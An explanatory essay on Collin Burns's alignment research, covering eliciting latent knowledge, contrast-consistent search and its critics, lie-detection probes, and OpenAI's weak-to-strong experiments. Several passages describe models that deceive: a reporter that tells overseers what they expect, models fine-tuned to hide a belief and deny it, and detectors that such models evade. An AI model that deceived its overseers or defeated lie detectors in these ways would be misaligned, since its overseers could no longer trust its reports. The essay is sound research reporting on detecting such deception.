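# Collin Burns on eliciting latent knowledge and supervising superhuman models

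## Burns's career and his argument for studying superhuman supervision now

Collin Burns is a machine learning researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He studies how to get AI models to be truthful and act as intended when they know more than their supervisors. Burns co-wrote several of the tests that developers used to track the progress of language models in the early 2020s. He then led two papers on this problem, one as a doctoral student at Berkeley (2022) and one at OpenAI (2023), and co-wrote a third at Anthropic (2025).

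All three papers concern future superhuman models, meaning models whose behaviour on important tasks is too complex for people to evaluate reliably. Burns had no such model to experiment on, so he worked with ordinary models and mostly ordinary questions, hoping that what works there will carry over to superhuman models. Much of his argument is about when that hope is reasonable.

### Training, supervision and latent knowledge

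A language model is a neural network that predicts text. In pretraining, developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters so that it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) a little better. The result, called a base model, has learned a great deal about the world, but it only continues text, and a likely continuation of a question may well be a common wrong answer.

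Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. To make a base model sort film reviews into positive and negative, a developer supplies thousands of labeled reviews and adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions match the labels. In zero-shot prompting, the user describes the task in words and reads the model's answer, without providing examples or changing the model.

While a network processes an input, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states, and passes it to the next layer. Researchers can record these numbers and look for information that never reaches the output.

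Developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer. Human raters compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns from these comparisons to give each response a score r. Usually, the probability that a rater prefers response a to response b is modelled as 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))), so a bigger gap in scores means a more confident prediction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI and its competitors turned base models into assistants this way. RLHF teaches a model to produce what raters approve of, which is the same as good behaviour only while raters can recognize good behaviour.

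Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check. Latent knowledge is whatever the model has learned and represents internally, whether or not it appears in the output. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, posed the problem in 2021 using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The owners still see a diamond, but the system's activations may well encode the theft. The owners could train a "reporter" to answer questions from those activations, using every case in which they know the truth. Two different reporters would answer all of those cases correctly. One translates what the system knows, and the other predicts what a person watching the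 camera would believe. Their answers differ only when the person is wrong, and the owners have no labels for those cases.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a solution that would work in the worst case, for any network that training might produce. Burns took up nearly the same problem in 2022 without that requirement. He was willing to rely on regularities that experiments showed real networks happen to have.

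### From Berkeley to Washington

Before he became a researcher, Burns solved Rubik's Cubes competitively, and in 2015 he set an official world record with a single solve in 5.25 seconds. His first paper, with Jesse Thomason and Wesley Tansey, proposed a statistical test for which inputs a black-box model relies on. The test replaces a feature with an uninformative substitute and checks whether the output changes more than chance would explain, while controlling the rate of false discoveries. He then became a PhD student at Berkeley with Jacob Steinhardt and Dan Klein. In a 2021 paper, he and Steinhardt examined post-hoc feature alignment, which adjusts a trained network so that its activation statistics on new data match those from training. They found that it helps with only a narrow range of changes in the data and sometimes does harm.

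During the same period, Burns worked on five benchmarks led by Dan Hendrycks, who was then also at Berkeley. Burns is second author on four of them and seventh of eleven on APPS, according to dblp's *Collin Burns* entry.

- MMLU (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*) tests knowledge and reasoning with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine.
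- ETHICS, the dataset in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, measures how well a model predicts ordinary moral judgements about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday conduct.
- MATH consists of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, each with a worked solution.
- APPS asks for computer programs that meet a description in plain English, and grades them by running them on test cases.
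- CUAD measures whether a model can find the clauses in a commercial contract that a lawyer would want to review.

Burns moved from Berkeley to OpenAI and joined its superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superhuman systems and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk he gave that December, days before the team released its first paper, Burns (2023) said OpenAI would offer $7 million in grants and over $2 million in prizes for follow-up work. That same week, OpenAI announced a single $10 million grants program, Superalignment Fast Grants. According to a note above the talk's transcript, the prizes never took place and the prize money went into the grants program, which explains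 most of the difference. The two sums add up to $10 million only if "over $2 million" meant close to $3 million or OpenAI added to the total.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other teams. Leike publicly complained that safety had lost out to products and that his group had struggled to get computing power. He and Burns both went to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* reports that Burns's LinkedIn profile lists December 2024 as his start date there. Both co-wrote the 2025 paper on fine-tuning models with labels the models produce themselves.

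In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Burns to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then replaced him within the month. CAISI evaluates the most advanced AI models; the Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. Accounts differ on whether Burns had properly started the job. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct*, wrote that the department chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was still going through onboarding. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign as director after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a legal fight with the administration over military uses of its models. Representative Ro Khanna wrote in a letter to the commerce secretary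 (Khanna, 2026) that Burns was removed four days into his tenure, but he cited the Post among his sources, so the letter adds little independent evidence.

Fall did not stay long either. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported his departure in July. Burns's website lists no employer, and it is unclear where he works now.

### From MMLU to models that people cannot judge

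Burns explains most plainly in his December 2023 talk why he thinks the supervision problem deserves experiments now, before superhuman models exist. He begins with a chart showing that models have taken less time to reach human-level scores on newer machine learning benchmarks than on older ones, counting from each benchmark's introduction. He and Hendrycks had designed MMLU to be hard enough to escape this trend, but in his words "it was solved after three years."

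MMLU scores support his claim. When the benchmark appeared in September 2020, the best model, GPT-3, got about 44 percent. Guessing gets 25 percent, and the benchmark's creators estimated expert performance at roughly 90. GPT-4 scored 86 percent in March 2023, and Google reported 90 percent for Gemini Ultra in the same month as the talk. MMLU is no longer useful for ranking leading models because their scores cluster near the top, and some of the remaining gap is due to errors in the benchmark. Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked a sample of its questions in 2024 and estimated that about 6.5 percent contain errors.

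Burns told his listeners not to trust any individual number on the chart too much, and he claimed only that broadly superhuman models are "very plausible" and might come soon. Even that claim needs a premise beyond the chart. People wrote the answer key for every benchmark on it, so a perfect score shows that a model matches people on questions people can grade. Burns extends the argument to models nobody can grade by adding that there is no reason for progress to stop once it reaches the human level. That seems right, though it is an extrapolation and he presents it as one.

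Burns uses a coding assistant to illustrate a problem with RLHF. Today a user might ask for a program that doubles a number and get back a few lines of code. The user can read them, see that an input of two gives four, and tell whether the assistant did what it was asked. The assistant may still get it wrong, but what matters for alignment is that the user can tell. If the assistant instead returns an enormous program that no person understands, the user can't tell whether it follows the instructions or is safe to run. Asking the assistant doesn't help, because the user can't check its answers about the code either. The user would have to guess when rating the program, and the reward model would be trained on those guesses.

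Burns had described in 2022 how this goes wrong when developers train a model to be truthful. Rewarding only claims that raters can assess wastes most of what a superhuman model knows, and less careful competitors will get more out of their models. If developers let raters judge claims beyond their competence, they will sometimes reward falsehoods that sound right.

### An experiment that resembles the future problem

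Researchers cannot test alignment methods on superhuman models before such models exist. Burns pointed out that even if they had one, they would not know how to measure its alignment. He thought most alignment research responded to this problem in one of two unsatisfactory ways. Theorists work on the future problem directly but lack the experimental feedback that has driven machine learning for a decade, and he worried that much of their work was ungrounded or intractable. Experimenters have that feedback, but most study failures of current models, which human supervision can already more or less handle.

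This division is slightly oversimplified. In 2021 Cotra had proposed a method she called sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model on a task they cannot judge well and experts then grade the outcome. Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tried a small version in 2022, partly on MMLU questions, and found that people working with an unreliable chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. But sandwiching aims to make the supervisor stronger, whereas Burns wanted to know how well a model can perform when its supervisor stays weak.

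His general recipe is to look for setups that are "analogous" to the future problem, meaning that they give results qualitatively similar to those researchers would see later. He has proposed two. The first, from 2022, is to use methods that need no human labels. Methods that learn from human judgements face a break where people can no longer judge reliably, but label-free methods need not, so their success on questions people can answer is some evidence about questions people can't. Burns did not count a base model's written answers as label-free, because they are predictions of what people would write, including their mistakes. Contrast-consistent search, his method for finding true answers in a model's activations, came out of this reasoning.

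The second proposal, from the 2023 talk, uses a model at the level of GPT-2, released in 2019, in place of the human supervisor and GPT-4 in place of the superhuman model. The experimenter fine-tunes the small model on correct labels for some task, has it label new examples, fine-tunes GPT-4 on those imperfect labels, and compares the result with a GPT-4 that had correct labels from the start. Burns said that aligning GPT-4 as well as it is aligned today, using only GPT-2 and no people, would be "a huge milestone", though not a solution. In the first trials, GPT-4 performed better than the small model but worse than its own best.

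The comparison has gaps, and Burns made improving the setup one of three tasks for the field, alongside finding better methods and understanding scientifically when and why they work. In the talk, he singled out the gap involving imitation. A superhuman model will probably be very good at simulating people, including their errors, whereas GPT-4 has had little practice at predicting what GPT-2 would say. A future student may therefore copy its teacher's mistakes more readily than GPT-4 does. The 2023 paper adds that pretraining text already contains human answers to many questions like those in the experiments. Weak labels may be drawing out knowledge that people have already written down, and no such text will exist for things no person knows. Both gaps tend to make results look better today than they would later.

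Current and superhuman models may also differ in what they represent. In 2022, Burns suspected that current language models represent something like "what a person would say is true" and perhaps nothing beyond it. He expected a superhuman model to represent what is actually true as well. If so, a method that finds truth in today's activations has had only one candidate to find, and it hasn't been tested on the hard part of ELK, which is choosing between the two.

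Burns closed the talk with five reasons for other researchers to join the work. It takes little computing power or preparation, so academics can do it and iterate quickly. It is closer to ordinary machine learning than any other alignment research he knew of, and people from neighbouring fields such as robustness could contribute at once. Whether a student can outperform its teacher is an interesting question even to people who don't care about alignment. He thought the problem very tractable and expected others to do much better than his own team had. His last reason, and his own motive for working on the problem, was that people will need to align superhuman models, possibly sooner than they expect, and he considered this one of the most promising routes. Only this last reason depends on the analogy being a good one.

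### Measuring success without an answer key

An audience member asked how, if people were the teachers and no correct labels existed, anyone would know that the model had generalized as they intended. This difficulty does not show up in the experiments because Burns had the correct labels and could use them to check that GPT-4 had improved on its teacher.

Burns granted that a direct test would be impossible. He suggested estimating how underspecified the generalization is. The labels and any other constraints on the model may leave only one way of extending the labels to new cases, or many ways with very different predictions. If there are many, he said, "we probably should not trust the generalization." He described this as mostly future work. A simple version might be to fine-tune the same strong model several times on the same weak labels, varying only the random elements of training,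 and count how often the copies disagree on new questions.

Such a check can reveal errors without any labels. If two copies disagree on a fraction d of yes-no questions, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those questions, so their error rates add up to at least d and one copy must be wrong on at least d/2 of all the questions. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the copies are right, because they might all have learned to predict what a human supervisor would say, like the second reporter in the vault story. They would then give the same wrong answers to the questions that people get wrong. To rule that out, a researcher needs some constraint that true answers satisfy and human opinions do not.

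## Finding true answers in a model's activations: contrast-consistent search

If a statement is true, its negation is false, which is easy to test. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks in a language model's activations for a signal with this property and treats it as the model's answer, without using labels or the model's written output. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) hypothesized in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that few other things a model represents would have this property. Much of the later criticism starts from the fact that people's opinions mostly have it too.

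### How CCS works

CCS needs a set of yes-no questions and a model whose activations researchers can record. The model itself stays unchanged.

1. Write each question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". This is a contrast pair. One version is true and the other false, and nobody needs to know which.
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations at the last token.
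3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be the final word.
4. Fit a probe, p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b). Here φ(x) is the adjusted activation, θ is a list of weights, b is a constant, and the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The weights θ pick out one direction in the space of activations.

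Call the probe's probability that the "Yes" version is true p⁺, and its probability that the "No" version is true p⁻. Training chooses θ and b to minimize the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

- consistency: (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²
- confidence: min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the confidence term penalizes this. With the confidence term alone, the probe could label both versions false.

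Suppose p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total loss of 0.05. The probe gives two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", 0.9 directly and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 indirectly, and CCS averages them to get 0.85. If p⁺ and p⁻ are both 0.5, the consistency loss is zero but the confidence loss is 0.5² = 0.25, so the total loss is 0.25.

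The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", because reversing every answer of a perfectly consistent probe leaves its loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues used the test labels to choose the assignment with higher accuracy, so CCS could never score below 50 percent. This added a small amount of supervision to a method presented as unsupervised. They also sketched a way to choose without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, exactly one is true, so the claim that both are true must be false. The side where the probe puts that claim is therefore the "false" side.

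### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. They used 1,000 examples from most datasets, with equal numbers of each answer, and wrote about nine prompts for each dataset. They compared CCS with calibrated zero-shot prompting, which takes the model's answers and shifts the threshold until they split evenly. As an upper bound, they trained an ordinary probe on the same activations with correct labels. They also tried a simpler label-free method that uses the top principal component, the direction along which the differences within contrast pairs vary most.

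| Accuracy (%) | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Top principal component | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |
| T0 (excluded from mean) | 90.5 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 90.5 |

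The mean leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Most of the four-point gain over prompting came from T5, which gained 12.7 points, while the other four models gained less than two on average. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, against 6.1 for calibrated prompting.

Burns cared more about whether CCS keeps working when a model's outputs are wrong. To test this, he and his colleagues began each prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This had little effect on most models' accuracy, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

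UnifiedQA's activations thus seem to encode correct answers even when its outputs are wrong, but a footnote weakens that interpretation. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so UnifiedQA may have made errors because the prompt was unusual, not because it was imitating the falsehoods in it. CCS also stayed accurate only on activations from the encoder, the part of UnifiedQA that processes the input. On activations from the decoder, which produces the output, its accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 percent.

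A smaller test with DeBERTa is more convincing on the narrower point that CCS doesn't merely reproduce the model's output. Burns and colleagues designed the prompts so that the output at the last token should contain little information about the answer. On Amazon reviews, using that output gave 71.6 percent accuracy, while CCS reached 93.7 percent.

### Burns's plan for a superhuman model

Burns wrote in an accompanying essay that he thought the paper showed that researchers can tell true from false using only unlabeled activations. Before the project, he hadn't been sure that anyone could do this better than chance. He did not think the paper established that current models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, or that CCS could catch a deliberately deceptive model, recover knowledge no person has, or separate what a model believes from what a person would say.

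He then asked what might go wrong with "GPT-n", a hypothetical and far more capable successor to GPT-3. He worried least that CCS was still unreliable, because he saw it as a prototype. He was more concerned that some of GPT-n's knowledge might not be connected to language, much as the game-playing program MuZero has superhuman knowledge of Go but can't express it in sentences. He also worried that CCS might find what a human would say instead of what is true.

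Burns answered the worry about language with an argument about prediction. If GPT-n's prompt lists extremely hard questions with correct answers, a good enough predictor should continue with more correct answers. Detecting that the text so far is true would help it do that. Burns therefore expected GPT-n to represent truth, or to do so after only modest changes in prompting or training.

For the worry about human opinion, he offered four hypotheses:

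- GPT-n will consistently represent only a few "truth-like" features, meaning features that obey the logic of truth.
- Researchers can find them all, perhaps by repeating a search like CCS and requiring each new feature to be uncorrelated with the ones already found.
- One of these features will be what GPT-n itself believes.
- Researchers can pick out that feature without labels.

Burns imagined two to eight candidate features at the last step and thought a thousand would not be much worse. To choose between them, he suggested using questions that no person can answer. A feature that tracks human opinion should be close to 50/50 on those questions, while one that tracks the model's own beliefs should be confident. This test would rule out simulated people who admit ignorance, but a simulated speaker who is confidently wrong would pass. Burns recognized this problem for a simulated misaligned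 AI and sketched a further test, based on the idea that a liar has to keep track of its lies.

Christiano, who had helped pose the ELK problem, replied that the main issue was whether "report the truth" is simpler to read out of a model than "give whatever answer minimizes the training loss", not whether the method uses labels. If a model represents truth very simply, for instance along a single direction, supervised probes should find it too. Christiano thought the odds were better than even that reporting the truth would be simpler, at least for some time past human level. Burns gave his own hypothesis a probability of 75–80 percent, most of which depended on being allowed to modify GPT-n.

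Christiano was also less impressed by the results. He expected a model to have clean internal features that closely track what it is about to output, so he found it unsurprising that CCS could match zero-shot prompting and considered only the improvement over prompting informative. He estimated that CCS closed about half the gap between prompting and the supervised probe. Based on the mean accuracies in the paper, it closed 40 percent of the gap from uncalibrated prompting and 24 percent of the gap from calibrated prompting.

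Another commenter argued against the hypothesis that there are few truth-like features. A model could store each of d facts along its own axis, with a positive value for the fact and a negative value for its denial. Each of the 2^d combinations of plus and minus signs across the axes would then give a direction that is consistent under negation. Real models probably don't store facts so neatly, but the example shows that consistency under negation alone can be a very weak constraint.

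### What the contrast pairs contribute

Scott Emmons pointed out in 2023 that the paper's results cast doubt on its explanation of why CCS works. Classifying by the top principal component involves no explicit consistency term, yet it averages 70.1 percent accuracy, compared with 71.2 percent for CCS. Emmons concluded that most of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and that the new loss function adds little.

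EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, gives a mathematical reason for this in its account of a successor to CCS. Let A and B be the scores that a direction gives to the "Yes" and "No" versions. The variance of their difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B). It is large when the scores are spread out, which resembles confidence, and when one goes up as the other goes down, which resembles consistency. Principal component analysis finds the direction that maximizes this variance, so it already favors roughly the same properties as CCS. Logic still plays a part through the way the pairs are constructed, and any standard method can then exploit it.

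Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each term of the loss in turn, using Llama-2-7b and five datasets on which CCS does well. Average accuracy stayed between 81 and 100 percent with only the confidence term, but fell to between 60 and 70 percent with only the consistency term. They attribute the drop to directions along which activations barely vary, which give every statement a probability of about 0.5 and so pass the consistency test trivially. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions along which activations vary a lot, and truth is often one of these in a well-made set of contrast pairs.

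CCS goes wrong when something else varies more than truth does. Schouten and Bloem rewrote the search so that it returns a ranked list of directions, and applied it to COPA, a dataset about causes and effects on which CCS does little better than chance. The top direction tracked whether an answer was pleasant or unpleasant, separating guests who "went hungry" from guests who "were gracious". Using the second direction to choose between answers gave the correct one 70 percent of the time. The model represented something close to the right answer, but less prominently than pleasantness.

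### Features that pass for truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss cannot single out truth. A probe can track any yes-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal, by outputting p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property and the reverse when it does not. The two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero. The theorem doesn't establish that a linear probe can express every such property or that training will find it, so the group at Google DeepMind ran experiments to see what happens in practice.

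Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of half their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, label-free methods that had classified the reviews well then did no better than chance. Principal component analysis sorted the prompts by the added word, and so did many of the CCS probes, depending on their random starting point. In a more natural version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's actual sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched the one Alice used. Supervised probes worked well throughout, so the model's activations still contained the correct answer.

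In the experiment closest to Burns's own worry, the prompt shows Alice classifying texts correctly except those about companies, which she gets wrong because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt never states her opinion on the question being asked. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave the answer Alice would give about companies, while the other label-free methods mostly stayed accurate. This result is less certain than the others because Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce it on three other models, where ordinary CCS remained accurate.

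Farquhar and colleagues also rejected Burns's hypothesis that a model will have few truth-like features. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs will be roughly consistent. Stricter logical tests would rule out the banana and shed features but not these sets of beliefs. This is the strongest objection to the plan for GPT-n, because it applies to any method that relies on consistency alone.

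Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that CCS can fail even without a planted distraction. They trained CS probes on LLaMA 30b with plain statements and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probes reached very low loss but only 50 to 57 percent accuracy. Most had learned to detect the word "not". At one layer, they gave statements without a negation an average probability of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01. Subtracting the averages should have hidden this difference. The published figures come from a probe with an extra hidden layer, which can detect patterns that remain after the subtraction, but Levinstein and Herrmann also tried several variants and got no better results.

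Training with correct labels did not solve the problem either. Supervised probes trained on ordinary statements scored between 37 and 56 percent on negated ones, and adding some negated statements to the training data raised the scores only to between 53 and 63 percent.

Another weakness is that CCS can fail when a dataset has unequal numbers of each answer, as *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports. Every dataset in the 2022 experiments had equal numbers. The weakness matters for the questions CCS was meant for, because someone without labels can't check the balance.

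In a retrospective review posted under Burns's essay about a year later, a reviewer credited him with trying something that many people, including the reviewer, had expected to fail, and with bringing label-free methods to a wider audience. But the reviewer thought the paper's claims were somewhat overstated and no longer considered CCS in its original form a particularly promising way to elicit knowledge.

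### Repairs, truth directions and lie detectors

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distractions before training the probe. They averaged the two activations in each contrast pair, which cancels whatever differs between "Yes" and "No", including truth. They then grouped pairs with similar averages and subtracted the means within each group. On film reviews with random words added, this raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 53 to 77 percent, compared with 94 percent for a supervised probe. They say the method does not help distinguish a model's own knowledge from knowledge it attributes to someone else.

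EleutherAI's successor, VINC-S, extends the principal-component method by favoring directions that score paraphrases alike and by optionally using labels. The group tested it on "quirky" models, which researchers had fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the name Bob appears in the prompt and to answer correctly when the name is Alice. The group trained the probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. This is a better test of ELK than ordinary benchmarks because the models were trained to give wrong answers in the test setting, and the test questions are harder than the training ones.

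The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Averaged over all layers, the best settings scored 0.648, compared with 0.63 for taking the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. The consistency term made results worse. EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful".

Research on truth directions has at least explained why probes have trouble with negation. Schouten and Bloem confirmed an earlier finding that models represent both truth and polarity (whether a sentence contains a negation). In Llama-2, they found one direction for whether a sentence is true and another for whether it would be true with the "not" removed. The two directions agree on sentences without negations, so a probe trained only on such sentences may learn either direction.

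Most recent work uses labeled examples to train probes that detect lying. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models can reliably mislead without saying anything false, so even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some deception.

Even outright lies are hard to detect. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors at the UK AI Security Institute. Two were activation probes, one used the probabilities a model gives to its answers, and one was a second model that read the first model's written reasoning. When prompts told models to lie, all four tended to work better on more capable models, across 31 models with up to a trillion parameters. Cooney and colleagues also re-examined a well-known 2025 probe, which had reportedly caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers with a 1 percent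 false-alarm rate. After they corrected an error in its calibration, it caught 73.2 percent.

They then fine-tuned 13 models to hide a belief. One believed that its user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. On models like this, the median accuracy of the probes and the probability-based detector fell from 81–85 percent to 50–65 percent, where 50 is chance. The model reading the written reasoning still scored 82 percent, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They had little choice, because researchers must establish what a model believes before they can show that it is lying, so they can test detectors only on lies that another method has already exposed.

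## Training strong models on weak models' labels: the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments

Burns had used probes to search a model's activations for answers without changing the model. In his next project, he fine-tuned strong models on labels from a less capable supervisor. He published the work in December 2023 as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with Pavel Izmailov and ten other researchers at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether a strong model trained this way would copy its supervisor's errors or outperform the supervisor.

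In his December talk *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which shares the paper's title, Burns said he had found both outcomes plausible beforehand. The strong model might learn to predict what the weak model would say, since training rewards exactly that. But a model like GPT-4 can already tell a positive review from a negative one. Labels that are right more often than not might be enough to identify the task, and the model could then do it to the best of its ability.

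### The setup and how to score it

The team followed the recipe from Burns's talk and split each task's training data in half. They trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for one half and used it to label the other. They then fine-tuned a large model, the strong student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance, called the strong ceiling, is a rough measure of the best the model can do on the task.

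The main score is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the ceiling is 90 percent and the student reaches 75 percent, PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

A model with a high PGR can still make many errors. Izmailov gave an example in which the supervisor scored about 62 percent and GPT-4's ceiling was about 90. A PGR of 0.8 would then mean 84 percent accuracy, or roughly one wrong answer in six. PGR is also unstable when the supervisor's accuracy is close to the ceiling, because a one-point change in accuracy can change PGR a lot.

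The models were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. None of them was GPT-2 itself, so "GPT-2-level" describes a small model of similar ability. The team used three kinds of task:

- 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to yes-no questions with roughly equal numbers of each answer
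- chess puzzles, in which the model has to write out the best next move
- the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, in which the model has to predict which of two responses a person preferred

The researchers checked their methods against correct labels many times while developing them, which nobody could do with a superhuman model. To limit how much this skewed their results, they did not use the full GPT-4 or about half of the language datasets until the end.

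### What plain fine-tuning achieved

On the language tasks, nearly every student outperformed its supervisor. PGR stayed above 20 percent even when the student was many orders of magnitude larger than its supervisor, and it was often above 50 percent for the largest students.

Results were weaker on chess. PGR could exceed 40 percent when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors, and for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew. Some students with very weak supervisors chose worse moves than the same models did without fine-tuning.

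On reward modeling, students usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent. This task matters most for the argument because RLHF depends on a reward model. The team concluded that RLHF with ordinary human supervision will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. In a February 2024 talk, also titled *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns said the team still did not understand why students did so much worse on reward modeling than on the other tasks.

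In December, an audience member asked Burns whether GPT-4 might do better by ignoring the weak labels. Burns answered that zero-shot prompting is competitive for the largest models but clearly worse for smaller ones. The paper's comparison on seven language tasks supports his answer. For the largest models, a prompt with five correctly labeled examples did about as well as fine-tuning on correct labels on many of the tasks. GPT-4's knowledge of these tasks was therefore fairly easy to elicit, which makes a high PGR on them less impressive.

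Burns and his co-authors still preferred fine-tuning to prompting. They thought prompting encourages a model to predict human text, whereas fine-tuning encourages it to output what it knows, however it learned it. The contrast seems too sharp to me as a general rule, since fine-tuning on human labels also rewards predicting what humans would say.

That weakness shows up in the training runs themselves.

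### Three ways to get more from weak labels

With unlimited data and training time, a student would reproduce the weak labels perfectly, errors included, and its PGR would be zero. Students began to reproduce the errors within a single pass through the data. When the gap between the models was wide, accuracy often rose and then fell as the student learned its supervisor's mistakes.

The auxiliary confidence loss is meant to prevent this by letting the student disagree:

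L = (1 − α)·CE(f, w) + α·CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's probability that the answer is "yes", w is the supervisor's probability, and f̂ is f rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a predicted probability that differs from its target. Training with this formula is equivalent to using a single blended target, (1 − α)w + αf̂.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8, and α, the weight on the student's own rounded answer, is 0.75. Plain fine-tuning would pull the student towards 0.3. The student's rounded answer is 1, so the blended target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, and the student keeps its answer. α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the weak labels dominate early.

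With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. OpenAI's summary, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, placed the resulting model's performance between that of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, as intended. But the loss slightly hurt smaller students, worsened results on two or three of the 22 datasets, and did not help with reward modeling.

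The confidence loss also relied on knowing how often each answer was correct. Because the datasets were balanced, the team set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counted as "yes". This usually made little difference, but related confidence losses do badly on very unbalanced data, as does CCS.

A more basic concern is that the loss strengthens the student's confident answers whether they are right or wrong. In February 2024, an audience member worried that giving priority to the stronger model's judgement might keep it from inheriting the weaker model's alignment. Burns replied that he pictured people as the supervisors, who would have to communicate the behaviour they want to a more capable model. The student would still need to form the right idea of what its supervisors want before its own answers start to dominate.

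In bootstrapping, the second technique, a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels new data for the next, and so on. On chess, the team put two intermediate models between supervisor and student, and accuracy kept improving with student size instead of levelling off as before. Bootstrapping gave only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modeling. This fits the earlier results, because chess was the task on which a wider gap between supervisor and student had clearly lowered PGR.

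For reward modeling, the team tried generative fine-tuning. Before using any weak labels, they trained the student to predict the text of the dataset's conversations and responses, without telling it which responses people preferred. They aimed to make response quality more salient in the model's representations. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when measured against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training. However, some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned from better examples than its weak supervisor could have supplied.

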